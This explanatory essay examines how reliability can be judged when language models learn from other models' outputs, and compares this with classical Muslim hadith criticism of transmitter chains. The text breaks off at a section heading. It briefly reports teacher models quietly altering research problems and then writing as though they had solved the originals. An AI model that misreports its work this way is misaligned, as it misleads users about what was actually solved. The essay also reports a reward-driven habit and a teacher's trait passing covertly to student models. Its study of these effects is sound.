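# Judging Reliability When Models Learn from the Outputs of Other Models

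## What changes when a model learns from another model?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing text. Until a few years ago, people had written almost all of that text. Developers now also use models to write lessons, solutions, code and conversations for training other models, and the public web, where most developers gather the rest of their material, also contains a good deal of model writing. A model can therefore pick up a mistake or habit from another model and pass it on to later ones, often with nothing in the text to show where it came from. How much to rely on a model depends partly on the earlier models whose writing it learned from.

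*MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in Bangla, started with 1,455 maths problems with known answers and used GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, to write a full solution to each. The researchers compared each solution's final answer with the known one, and if the two differed, they discarded the solution or had GPT-5.4 produce another. They also read a subset by hand, fixing small language errors and rejecting invalid reasoning. After removing duplicates and unfinished solutions, they had 1,436 examples, and they used 1,030 of these to train small models.

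Training a model means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The long first stage, pretraining, often runs over trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and yields a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not specialized for any particular task. Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In the Bangla study, GPT-5.4 is the teacher, the model that produces the training data, and the small model that trains on this data is the student. Distillation means training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher's solutions are synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model rather than recorded from people or the world. A verifier is whatever decides which synthetic items stay in the training set, whether a script, a person or another model.

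The arithmetic of distillation explains why the verifier matters so much. At each position in the teacher's text, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes the student's weights, written θ, so as to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens the teacher wrote. The total falls as the student gives those tokens higher probability. No part of it depends on whether the teacher was right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describe fine-tuning in these terms and warn that errors in the data can spread into the model's behaviour. In the Bangla study the automatic check covered only final answers, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out would have passed it. The researchers knew this: checking every proof in full would have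 cost too much, and they do not present the solutions as verified proofs.

Now suppose a tutor uses the student model to answer questions on a homework site. Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly scans the public web and publishes the scans, copies the page. A developer then downloads the scan and pretrains a new model on it. Nothing on the page shows that a small model wrote the answer or that GPT-5.4 taught that model. The new model could be GPT-5.4's successor. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) point out in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that a student's text may enter the web and be used to update its own teacher. They draw such arrangements as a graph, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Human writing is a point in the graph with no incoming arrows.

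A chain is a path through that graph, the ordered list of transmitters between an origin and the version in hand. A transmitter is any person, copy, program or model that receives material and passes it on. Provenance is the record of where the material came from and what happened to it on the way.

### Claims, distributions and dispositions

The easiest case to picture is a particular claim passing down a chain of models, for instance that some theorem holds or that some paper exists. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level maths problems, researchers had two openly available teacher models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, write 220,000 attempted solutions. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, judged 1,000 of the attempts and marked only 3.7 and 4.3 percent of them correct. The teachers often made up citations for open problems. In an early experiment, the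 researchers fine-tuned a small student model on the unfiltered attempts, and it produced degenerate text and hallucinations (false statements in a confident tone).

A distribution is the overall pattern of a model's output: what is common in it, what is rare and what never appears. It can go wrong without any false statements, so fact-checking individual answers can miss the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. OpenAI's staff traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins.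 The rate also rose in answers without the personality, and the staff found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before they understood the cause. They attribute the spread to a feedback loop in which the reward made the word more frequent and the models' own answers were then reused as training examples. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the reused answers from the effect of the reward, so the case does not show how much of the habit came from training on model outputs.

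The more common worry about distributions is model collapse. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how, when each generation of models is trained on the previous one's text, the output becomes less and less varied and drifts away from real data.

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in some way, such as favouring one option or misleading the user. In four of the *ResearchMath-14K* attempts, the teacher altered the problem without saying so, by narrowing its conditions or presenting a related result, and then wrote as though it had solved the original. Each of the four is a false claim about one problem. A student trained on a great many of them might also acquire the habit of altering problems and apply it to ones the teacher never saw, which would be worse. The experiment did not test for this. A student can also acquire a disposition from text that shows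 no sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, students acquired a teacher's preference for owls by training only on number sequences, an effect that the researchers call subliminal learning. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish this effect from model collapse, which always makes a model worse and builds up over many rounds, whereas subliminal learning takes a single round and may pass on something harmless.

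A safeguard for claims may do nothing about dispositions, and it may even damage the distribution. As an invented example, suppose a teacher solves 95 percent of easy problems and 40 percent of hard ones. From 500 of each, the answer check keeps 475 easy solutions and 200 hard ones. Every remaining answer matches the known one, but hard problems have fallen from half of the training set to about 30 percent. The check also passes correct solutions from a teacher with a bad disposition. Mixing in human writing can restore rare content, but it doesn't remove a false citation from the synthetic part. Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's prevented subliminal learning in the owl experiments, but it doesn't protect the student from a wrong formula that the teacher states explicitly.

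### How much training data now comes from models

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose that they train on model output, but neither says what share of the training data it makes up. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models as sources of synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives only the kinds of model used, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, and notes that some were Anthropic models not on the market. For the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources.

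Developers of open models publish more numbers. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe pretraining a model on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. The data company DatologyAI had generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model family. If all of them went into the mix once, they would make up about two-fifths of it. About 6.5 trillion of them are rephrased web pages, for which a model turned an existing page into questions and answers, for example, or gave it a more instructive tone. The maths data in *K2-Horizon* (2026) starts from about 250 million problems, with solutions by Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. *It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, describing models pretrained only on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

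Developers train models on other models' outputs because it works, at least on the measures they report. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA researchers added synthetic legal text to a smaller model's pretraining, and its average score on legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with its R1 model. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company found that these models outperformed small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. One of the models trained on synthetic text derived from Wikipedia declined to answer about 67 percent of the subjects outside its source articles, compared with 7 percent for a web-trained model. This caution is useful, and it is a reason not to treat synthetic data as simply worse data. A fully synthetic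 corpus may even be easier to examine than a web crawl, because it is derived from a known set of articles.

Models can learn from other models' outputs through web text without anyone deciding that they should. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans and estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 scan contained text that a model wrote or edited. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. It is higher for English-only pages (32.8 percent) than for pages with no English (17.0 percent), and higher for .com pages (29.5 percent) than for .edu and .gov pages (about 6 percent).

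These estimates rest on automatic detectors, which miss some model-written text and flag some human-written text. The researchers measured these errors on labelled texts and on scans from before 2022, when nearly every hit had to be a false alarm, and corrected the estimates accordingly. The 24 percent figure is not a reliable guide to the share of model writing in anyone's training data, because developers filter and reweight what they download. It also counts a page whose human author had a model revise the wording the same as a page that a model wrote outright.

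Even a developer who avoids synthetic data can end up with some. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But they found that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that the base model may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Based on the growth rates above, model-generated text was then less than half as common on the web as it is now.

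### What a judge of the chain needs to know

Someone judging the last model in a chain wants to know which earlier models it learned from, directly or indirectly, how good each one was, whether any are missing from the record, and whether chains that look separate have a model in common.

It can take some work to identify the models that transmitted a statement. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents a model whose training data includes Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a collection that NVIDIA produced with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was built from the base model whose training web pages contained OpenAI answers. A statement by an OpenAI model may therefore have reached EngGPT2 through a web page, DeepSeek-V3 and an NVIDIA dataset, and a reader has to compare two technical reports to see that route.

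A teacher model's quality is hard to express as a single grade. GPT-OSS-120B is one of the two models that supplied solutions for the 250 million problems in *K2-Horizon*, and one of the two whose attempts at research-level problems were about 4 percent correct. A model can teach school algebra well but open conjectures very poorly, so a judge who knows only which model wrote the solutions learns little about their quality.

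Training data can also lose the record of its transmitters. Another part of the *K2-Horizon* data consists of tutoring dialogues between two models. When the developers turn a dialogue into a training document, they delete the tutor's private reasoning and put its messages where the user's would go, so a later reader could easily think a person wrote them. With web text, the missing fact may be just a date. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers who name Common Crawl do not say which version they used. A Common Crawl scan from 2019 contains almost no model writing, while one from August 2026 has some on a quarter of its pages.

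Two models' training data can also come from the same source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same NVIDIA collection that went into EngGPT2, and the collection's maths portion alone makes up 4.1 percent of the training mix. If the two models give the same answer to a maths question, they may have reached it independently, or both may be repeating the same Qwen3 solution.

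People dealt with these problems long before there were models. Courts made rules about when a witness may repeat what someone else said, and editors of ancient texts used shared copying mistakes to work out which manuscript descends from which. From about the eighth century, Muslim scholars graded the reliability of individual men and women who had passed on hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved.

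## How did Muslim scholars grade the people who passed on reports?

Early Muslims looked to the Prophet's words to settle questions of law, belief and politics, so people had a reason to invent sayings that supported their views. Brown (2021), in *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, recounts that both sides invented sayings in the civil war between the caliph Ali and Mu'awiya, the governor of Syria. Ali's supporters claimed that the Prophet had told Muslims to kill Mu'awiya if they saw him in the Prophet's pulpit. The Companions, who had known or at least seen the Prophet, could often catch such inventions. False reports multiplied after Anas ibn Malik, the last of the major Companions, died in 711.

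Scholars responded by asking for sources. Ibn Sirin, a student of Anas, recalled that nobody had asked about the isnad until civil strife began, when people wanted names so that they could ignore the reports of heretics. The jurist al-Shafi'i, who died in 820, compared collecting knowledge without an isnad to gathering firewood at night, when one may pick up a viper with the wood. But according to Little (2022), in *A Summary of Early Sunni Hadith Criticism*, early attitudes to hadith ranged from uncritical acceptance to wholesale rejection, and the critical approach prevailed only from the early ninth century, in the movement that became Sunni Islam.

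A hadith with a short chain reads: Malik, from al-Zuhri, from Anas, that the Prophet entered Mecca at its conquest wearing a mail helmet and ordered the killing of an enemy named Ibn Khatal. The three names are the isnad and the rest is the matn. Anas was the Companion, al-Zuhri a scholar who died in 742, and Malik a jurist of Medina who died in 795. A critic started with whoever had told him the hadith and worked back one link at a time, because until he had verified a link, he had only somebody's claim that the earlier part of the chain existed.

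Demanding an isnad stopped people from attributing folklore to the Prophet without naming their sources. It did little against a determined forger, who could invent the names too. Critics therefore had to find out who the named people were and how accurately they had passed on other reports.

### From a name to a verdict

Some chains named only "someone", "Ahmad" or "a group of people in Medina", and critics couldn't grade people they couldn't identify. By the mid-ninth century they had settled on a rule that a person counted as unknown, and his report as unreliable, unless two well-known transmitters identified him and narrated hadith from him. Identifying people was a large job in itself. Al-Bukhari, the most revered of the Sunni hadith critics, wrote a huge biographical dictionary of transmitters. Christopher Melchert, writing in Sijpesteijn and Adang's *Islam at 250* (2020), sampled 200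 of its entries and found that only 6 percent gave a verdict on the person's trustworthiness. He concludes that al-Bukhari wrote the dictionary to identify the names in chains.

Once a critic had identified a transmitter, he gathered all the reports that person had passed on. Collections arranged by narrator helped, but he also needed a very good memory. For each report, he then checked whether the same teacher's other students had passed it on too. If they backed up a very high share of the transmitter's reports, across all the teachers he cited, the critic considered him accurate. Critics stopped using a transmitter who often credited famous teachers with things that none of their other students recognised.

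Critics also used the comparison to judge reports that only one person had. If Y and Z confirmed what X reported from teachers B, C and D, critics gave some credit to X's report from teacher A, even if nobody else had it. The hadith about Ibn Khatal has only one chain, but critics accepted it because they had found so much support for Malik's and al-Zuhri's other reports. They would have rejected a unique report from al-Zuhri, who had many respected students, if it had come from an obscure one.

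They also considered whether a narrator had had the chance to hear things others had not. Someone asked the critic Abu Hatim al-Razi to fault a man for narrating things from the Egyptian scholar Layth that nobody else had heard. Abu Hatim pointed out that the man was Layth's secretary, had travelled with him and had spent much time alone with him.

Melchert's chapter in Sijpesteijn and Adang describes two experts who judged the same evidence differently. Al-Tirmidhi, a compiler who had studied with al-Bukhari, asked him about a report that hellfire will not touch an eye that has wept from fear of God or kept watch in God's path. Al-Bukhari objected to one man in the chain, Ata' al-Khurasani. Ata' had credited a story about someone breaking the Ramadan fast to Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab, a scholar of Medina, but when one of Sa'id's students asked Sa'id about it, he denied having told it that way.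 Ata' had also quoted Sa'id on a point about prayer, and another transmitter had quoted Sa'id differently. Al-Tirmidhi replied that Qatada had quoted Sa'id just as Ata' had, but al-Bukhari said he thought Qatada had got it from Ata'.

If al-Bukhari was right, the two witnesses were a single source, like two models repeating the same Qwen3 solution. But he offered no evidence, and a critic who can dismiss inconvenient agreement without evidence can reach any verdict he likes. Al-Tirmidhi was not persuaded, because Malik and other respected scholars had transmitted from Ata' and he had never heard of an early critic who faulted Ata'. He kept the report in his collection and labelled it sound but uncorroborated.

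The method works only when scholars have enough of a transmitter's reports to judge him by. In another exchange, al-Bukhari rejected a legal maxim partly because he knew of no other hadith from its transmitter, Makhlad ibn Khufaf.

### Accuracy and integrity

Critics kept accuracy separate from what they called uprightness, which covered a person's honesty, conduct and religious belief. Later theorists made formal rules about uprightness, and by the mid-tenth century one declared that all Sunni critics accepted reports from a heretic as long as he was not an extremist and did not try to convert others. Brown shows that the great ninth-century critics did not follow this rule. Al-Bukhari included two hadith from an extreme member of the Kharijites, a sect that Sunnis considered heretical. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, whose collection ranks beside al-Bukhari's, included a known Shiite's report that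 only a believer loves Ali, the sort of report one would expect a Shiite to favour.

Muslim scholars mainly wanted someone who repeated things correctly. Ibn Ma'in, a Baghdad critic with a reputation for harshness, called the Shiite Abd al-Rahman ibn Salih trustworthy and said that he would "rather fall from the sky than misrepresent half a word". Another transmitter, Isma'il ibn Ulayya, once got so drunk that he had to go home on the back of a donkey, and critics went on accepting his hadith. Scholars also relied on such people out of necessity, because few hadith would have survived without them. The ninth-century biographer Ibn Sa'd remarked of one staunch Shiite that scholars wrote down his hadith because they had to.

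One critic, a student of Ibn Ma'in named al-Juzjani, did try to grade transmitters partly on their beliefs. Su (2025), in a study of al-Juzjani's book on transmitters, argues that he may have been the first and only critic to do so systematically. He ranked honest transmitters with deviant beliefs just above weak ones, and accepted their reports only if the reports were already well known and did not support the transmitter's sect. He therefore downgraded some of the leading hadith scholars of Kufa, an Iraqi city with many Shiites. Muslim placed two of these scholars in his highest rank. Later critics often quoted al-Juzjani's individual verdicts but did not adopt his scheme.

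A reputation for piety did not make a narrator reliable either. Sa'id ibn Sinan, from Homs in Syria, was so well known for his virtue that people prayed for rain through him. Al-Juzjani went through his hadith, found nothing to corroborate them and suspected forgery. Abu Isma narrated hadith on the merits of reading particular chapters of the Qur'an. When people asked him why none of his source's other students had them, he admitted he had made them up because he thought Muslims were neglecting the Qur'an for law and history.

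Accuracy could not make up for dishonesty. Al-Shadhakuni, who died in 848 or 849, had the best memory for hadith of his time and one of the largest collections, but critics excluded him altogether because he altered hadith to suit the occasion. He once told a gathering that he knew a hadith from Rayy that Abu Zur'a, one of the city's two leading critics, did not know. His listeners assumed he had invented it on the spot. Excluding him made sense because comparing a person's reports with those of his fellow students is a good way to find people who forget or muddle things, but a liar with an excellent memory knows what the other students transmit. He can keep most of his reports in line with theirs and invent others only when it matters.

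### The eight grades

The first critics judged transmitters informally, without fixed terms. Shu'ba ibn al-Hajjaj, one of the earliest, who died in Basra in 777, told one transmitter that his written notes were good but his memory was worthless. For an article on the website Islamic Origins, Little collected 1,085 judgements by 127 scholars on the people in the chains of a single hadith. Most of the eighth-century judgements are informal or exaggerated, and technical terms such as "reliable" and "weak" become the norm only in the ninth century. Even then, different critics could use the same term in different senses. By the early tenth century the vocabulary had settled, and Ibn Abi Hatim al-Razi, Abu Hatim's son, arranged it in eight grades.

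| Grade | Term | What a scholar could do with the person's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | Use them as legal proof without hesitation |
| 2 | Sincere | Record them, and use them as proof if something else supports them |
| 3 | Venerable | Use them as corroboration, depending on their strength |
| 4 | Righteous | Use them as corroboration, depending on their strength |
| 5 | Lenient | Use them as corroboration |
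| 6 | Not strong | Still use them as corroboration |
| 7 | Weak | Use them as corroboration but never on their own |
| 8 | Liar, abandoned | Nothing |

Only people in the top grade could prove a point by themselves. People in grades three to seven all helped in much the same way, by showing that someone else's report had a basis. The critic Ibn Hibban said that one such transmitter, Ibn Abi al-Zinad, had a poor memory and often made mistakes. Scholars could not argue from a report that only Ibn Abi al-Zinad transmitted, but they could rely on him where reliable people had transmitted the same thing.

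This is reasonable if the weakness is forgetfulness. Two forgetful people who heard a saying separately will both make mistakes, but they are unlikely to make the same one, so where they agree they are probably both right. A liar's agreement is much weaker evidence, because he may have copied the report he appears to confirm.

People could also get the bottom grade without lying. Shu'ba rejected the reports of those who made many mistakes, or who would not give up a hadith that everyone else agreed was an error. Critics could not be much stricter than that, because, as Ibn Mahdi, one of Shu'ba's successors in Basra, warned, if they abandoned everyone who sometimes erred but was mostly sound, "all the people's hadiths would disappear".

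Scholars did not always agree on who belonged in the lowest grade. Su reports that al-Juzjani told Ibn Ma'in he had written down the hadith of Sa'id ibn Sinan, the pious man from Homs, to use for corroboration. Ibn Ma'in answered that these hadith were not fit even for that, because they were lies.

### Why one person could have several grades

A single grade often hid large differences in how reliably a transmitter reported from different teachers. Ibn Ma'in considered Qabisa reliable except in what he reported from Sufyan al-Thawri, because Qabisa had been very young when he heard it. He found Ma'mar's reports from al-Zuhri sound, but those from three other teachers confused and full of errors. Ibn Ma'in and two other critics accepted Ja'far ibn Burqan in general but distrusted what he transmitted from al-Zuhri.

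Critics also considered a transmitter's place, age and method. One critic accepted what Ibn Abi al-Zinad had taught in Medina and rejected what he had taught in Baghdad. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the Baghdad jurist and critic, trusted one man's written notes but said he sometimes slipped when he recited from memory. He discounted what people had heard from another man after that man went blind. A grade for one relationship or one period is more informative than an overall grade.

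Some contradictions in Little's sample on Islamic Origins may come from this habit of judging people teacher by teacher, but others look like plain disagreement. Ibn Hanbal called Suwayd ibn Sa'id reliable, while Ibn Ma'in said it would be lawful to shed his blood. Critics also contradicted themselves. Ibn Ma'in described another transmitter at different times as reliable, unobjectionable and weak, and in the sample Ibn Hanbal calls the historian al-Waqidi both reliable and a liar.

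Later scholars adjusted for what they knew of each critic's temperament, giving great weight to approval from a harsh critic like Ibn Ma'in. Al-Juzjani disliked Shiism so strongly that they discounted his attacks on Shiites, but if he approved of someone, they could be sure the person had no Shiite leanings. They also set aside the verdicts of personal enemies. Malik had called Ibn Ishaq, the author of a famous biography of the Prophet, an antichrist, but the two men were in a well-documented feud, and Shu'ba thought Ibn Ishaq impeccable.

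Where critics still disagreed, later scholars generally followed the rule that criticism outweighs approval if the critic gives a reason. The rule makes sense because someone who approves of a transmitter may not know about the fault the critic found. Asking for a reason also protects the transmitter from spite and gives others something to check. The critic Ibn Adi often reversed an earlier condemnation after checking the person's hadith and finding none that lacked corroboration. But Little notes that the overwhelming majority of verdicts, in his sample and in hadith literature generally, come without any argument. A later reader who finds only the word "weak" cannot tell whether the critic had compared hundreds of reports or merely disliked the man.

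### Objections to the method

Sunni critics did not apply any of this to the Companions, the first link in the chain. By about 900, Sunnis held that every Companion was upright, and the accepted definition of a Companion included anyone who had seen the Prophet even for a moment while a believer and had died a Muslim. Abu Zur'a said that whoever criticised a Companion was a heretic. The writer Fatima Mernissi challenged this view over a hadith, passed on by a Companion named Abu Bakra, that people who entrust their affairs to a woman will never prosper. Abu Bakra and three others had once testified to an act of adultery, and when one of the four withdrew, the caliph had Abu Bakra and the other two flogged for false accusation. Mernissi argued that Abu Bakra should be rejected as a transmitter by Malik's standard, which required transmitters to be truthful outside hadith as well.

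The fourteenth-century theologian Ibn Taymiyya answered this kind of objection by conceding that the Companions were not perfect, that one had lied and another was a known drunkard, but maintaining that none had ever lied about the Prophet. Brown adds that the critics had no real way of testing that generation, because al-Zuhri, the earliest critic, had met only the youngest Companions. Both points explain why the exemption arose, but neither is evidence that the Companions were accurate. The critics did not hold a lack of evidence against the Companions, as they did with everyone else in the chain.

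The Companions themselves had been less trusting. The caliph Umar made one of them find a second witness for a rule about knocking on doors. When another Companion reported the Prophet as saying that women, beasts and houses could be bad omens, the Prophet's wife Aisha objected that he had only been describing a pagan superstition. An honest person could easily make that mistake, so a guarantee of honesty doesn't rule it out.

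Grading people by agreement can also look circular. A critic calls a transmitter accurate because his reports match those of reliable fellow students, and calls those students reliable because their reports match one another's. If most of a teacher's students had picked up the same error, a student who remembered correctly would look weak.

Critics had some ways out of the circle. They could sometimes ask the teacher, as Sa'id's student did about the Ramadan story. Shu'ba found that seven reports one man claimed to have heard from a teacher had never come from that teacher. Many critics thought Ibn Ishaq careless about his sources even though he was central to hadith transmission in Medina, so transmitting a lot didn't guarantee a good grade. Critics also approved people outside their own sect, accepting Ibn Uqda, a fervent Shiite, as an authority on other transmitters.

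Dates of birth and death were a less independent check than they look on whether two people could have met. Melchert argues in Sijpesteijn and Adang that scholars mostly worked the dates out from the chains themselves. The sources give five different years of death for the Syrian jurist al-Awza'i. Doctrine could also affect a grade. Ibn Adi saw no problem with the Yemeni transmitter Abd al-Razzaq apart from some hadith that praised the Prophet's family and disparaged others.

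The comparison gives good evidence of what a teacher told his students but much weaker evidence of what the Prophet said, because the students all depended on that teacher for everything earlier in the chain.

Another objection is that some scholars graded people they had never met. The largest group of verdicts in Little's sample, 176, comes from al-Dhahabi, who wrote in the fourteenth century about people who had mostly been dead for hundreds of years. The usual defence is that he didn't need to meet them, because anyone who has the reports can judge accuracy by comparing them. This works only while the reports survive. The Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti admitted that by the fifteenth century critics no longer had many of the notebooks and dictation records that their tenth-century predecessors had used. The defence also doesn't cover honesty and conduct. A later scholar can learn about those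 only from other people's statements, which must themselves reach him through a chain of reporters.

Scholars of Twelver Shiism, the largest branch of Shia Islam, have argued openly about whether to trust verdicts on narrators when the sources aren't named. Their main biographical works include those of al-Najashi and al-Tusi, who wrote in the eleventh century and rarely said how they had learned about people who lived long before them. Muhammad Asif Mohseni, who died in 2019, objected that nobody can examine the people who passed on this information if the compilers don't list them. Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, whose view remains dominant, held that the verdicts came from earlier authorities and that the compilers' own reliability is reason enough to trust those verdicts.

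Al-Khoei's answer addresses the suspicion that the compilers made things up, but an honest compiler can still pass on someone else's mistake. Sunni critics had seen the same risk in al-Zuhri. They respected his opinion of other transmitters but rejected his hadith when he didn't name the person who had told him. The argument matters a great deal to Twelver scholars because Ibrahim ibn Hashim al-Qummi, who brought the hadith of Kufa to the Iranian city of Qom, appears in thousands of their chains, and neither al-Najashi nor al-Tusi explicitly calls him reliable.

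## How were broken, disguised and forged chains detected?

Critics called a chain broken if someone was missing from it. This happened when a transmitter quoted a person he hadn't heard the report from and left out the person who had told him. Critics couldn't grade the missing person without knowing who he was, so they treated the report as unreliable, however good the remaining transmitters were.

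To find breaks, hadith critics compared the teacher's date of death with the student's age and asked whether the two had ever been in the same place. This exposes the crudest cases. Al-Tabarani, a collector who died in 971, had a hadith with only three people between himself and the Prophet, who died in 632, and no other hadith scholar transmitted anything from one of the three. But al-Bukhari seldom argued from dates. Melchert, in Sijpesteijn and Adang, went through 717 comments in a book where al-Tirmidhi recorded the opinions of al-Bukhari, his teacher, and noticed only one that rejected a report because of a date of birth. In it, al-Bukhari said that Alqama ibn Wa'il was born six months after his father died and so had heard nothing from him. Yet in his biographical dictionary, al-Bukhari wrote that Alqama did hear from his father, and that it was Alqama's brother who was born after their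 father's death.

The wording of a chain was often more useful. Someone who said "he narrated to me" or "I heard" claimed to have received the report directly, whereas "according to" left this unclear. Brown describes a student who received a book of hadith from the Syrian jurist al-Awza'i and asked whether he could now say "he narrated to me". Al-Awza'i had not narrated the contents to him, so he told the student to say "according to al-Awza'i". Scholars ranked a book received this way well below one that teacher and student had read aloud together, and they did not trust a book that someone had merely found.

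Hadith critics disagreed about when to accept "according to" as evidence that one person had heard a report from another. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj accepted it if the two had lived at the same time and had probably met. Two eleventh-century scholars, Ibn Abd al-Barr and al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, wanted proof of at least one meeting. Each side said the great critics had agreed with it. Even a proven meeting doesn't show that the student heard a particular report, so the most careful critics checked a transmitter's reports one by one. Shu'ba studied the hadith of his teacher Qatada until he could say that Qatada had heard only three of them from Abu al-Aliya.

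### Hidden sources

A transmitter could also word a chain to hide the person who had told him the report, which critics called tadlis. Sometimes this was innocent. A student who left a lesson to relieve himself would get the hadith he had missed from a classmate, and later he might say only "the teacher said", which was true. Others hid a source because critics thought him unreliable or a heretic. Al-A'mash, a famous scholar of Kufa, is supposed to have persuaded a man to tell him a hadith that had come from Hisham, from Sa'id, from Mujahid, and then to have passed it on as coming straight from Mujahid, leaving three people out of the chain. The story comes from a rationalist who collected embarrassing anecdotes about hadith scholars, so it may be unfair to al-A'mash, but it shows how easily a transmitter could hide his sources.

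Critics questioned transmitters about their sources and learned whom each man tended to leave out. They could hardly exclude everyone who had ever left out a source, since Shu'ba was the only one known never to have done so. Sufyan ibn Uyayna, a Meccan scholar, left out only reliable people, so critics accepted his chains even when they didn't make clear whether he had heard the report himself. Ibn Ishaq often left out weak sources, so they relied on him only when he said outright that he had heard the report. The rule is sensible, but critics could apply it only if they knew the names the transmitter was hiding. Al-Hakim al-Naysaburi, a critic who died in 1014, was stricter and counted it as tadlis whenever Sufyan quoted al-Zuhri without saying that he had heard him.

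Scholars born too late to have met the Prophet sometimes quoted him without naming a source, which left a visible gap in the chain. Critics nearly always rejected such reports, but made exceptions for scholars whose missing source they thought they could identify. Al-Shafi'i accepted those of Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab because he concluded that Sa'id had left out his father-in-law, the Companion Abu Hurayra, who knew more hadith than any other Companion. Critics disagreed about al-Hasan al-Basri, a preacher and ascetic of Basra who died in 728. Ibn Sirin, who knew him, said that al-Hasan would take hadith from anyone. Yahya al-Qattan, a critic of the next century, replied that he had found versions with full chains for all but two of al-Hasan's reports. Those versions are good evidence for al-Hasan's reports only if people did not add the chains later because the reports needed them.

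### Looking for a second chain

People did forge chains, and Brown thinks they did so more often than they forged texts. The theologian Amr ibn Ubayd wanted to use a well-known and acceptable hadith in debate but had no chain for it, so he claimed to have it from his teacher. Al-Daraqutni, a Baghdad critic who died in 995, described a worse case. A man forged a notebook of hadith in praise of human reason. Dawud ibn al-Muhabbar took the notebook and gave the hadith new chains, and then a third man and a fourth did the same. A reader would have found four sets of chains leading to four different scholars, all for sayings that one person had made up.

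Critics therefore had to decide whether a second chain was real support. Ibn Hibban explained how he searched for such support, using the example of Hammad ibn Salama. Hammad reports something from Ayyub, from Ibn Sirin, from Abu Hurayra, from the Prophet, and none of Ayyub's other students reports it. Ibn Hibban advises the critic not to blame Hammad yet, because Hammad may never have said it. The critic first checks whether Hammad's students in general report it from him or only one of them does. If several do, Hammad did narrate it, and even a weak student's report helps to establish that.

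The critic then works back towards the Prophet. He checks whether any reliable person besides Ayyub transmits the report from Ibn Sirin. If not, he looks for a reliable person besides Ibn Sirin who transmits it from Abu Hurayra, and failing that, for anyone besides Abu Hurayra who transmits it from the Prophet. If he finds someone at any step, the report has some basis. If he finds nobody, and the report also contradicts what these men are otherwise known to have transmitted, Ibn Hibban concludes that it is a forgery and that the person who narrated it alone forged it.

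How much corroboration proves depends on where in the chain it appears. A matching report from a second student of Ibn Sirin confirms only that Ibn Sirin taught it. A report from another Companion doesn't depend on Abu Hurayra, and critics accepted this kind of support even when the wording differed, as long as the meaning was the same. Finding where the corroboration stops also shows whom to suspect.

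This method would have caught Dawud ibn al-Muhabbar, whom critics considered worthless and whose own name appeared in his chains. It works much less well when a respected person copied the report from a colleague and then named a better source. Al-Bukhari suspected this when Qatada and Ata' quoted Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab in the same way on a point about prayer.

Even an unbroken chain of excellent transmitters could contain a mistake, which critics called a hidden defect. They looked for these by collecting and comparing every version of a report. In one common defect, someone had turned a remark by a Companion or a later scholar into a saying of the Prophet. If most respected transmitters attributed the remark to a Companion, critics treated a single chain to the Prophet as an error, even if that chain was strong. Al-Daraqutni, whose book on hidden defects fills eleven printed volumes, found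 such an error in Muslim's famous collection. He traced the words of a report on how believers will see God on the Day of Judgment to a scholar of the generation after the Companions. Sometimes transmitters admitted their own changes. Sufyan ibn Uyayna reported that the Prophet used to seek God's protection from four things, then said that the original hadith had only three and that he had added one but no longer knew which.

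Comparing versions reveals a mistake that one person made and others did not. If the mistake was made before the chains divided, every version contains it, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

### Judging the text itself

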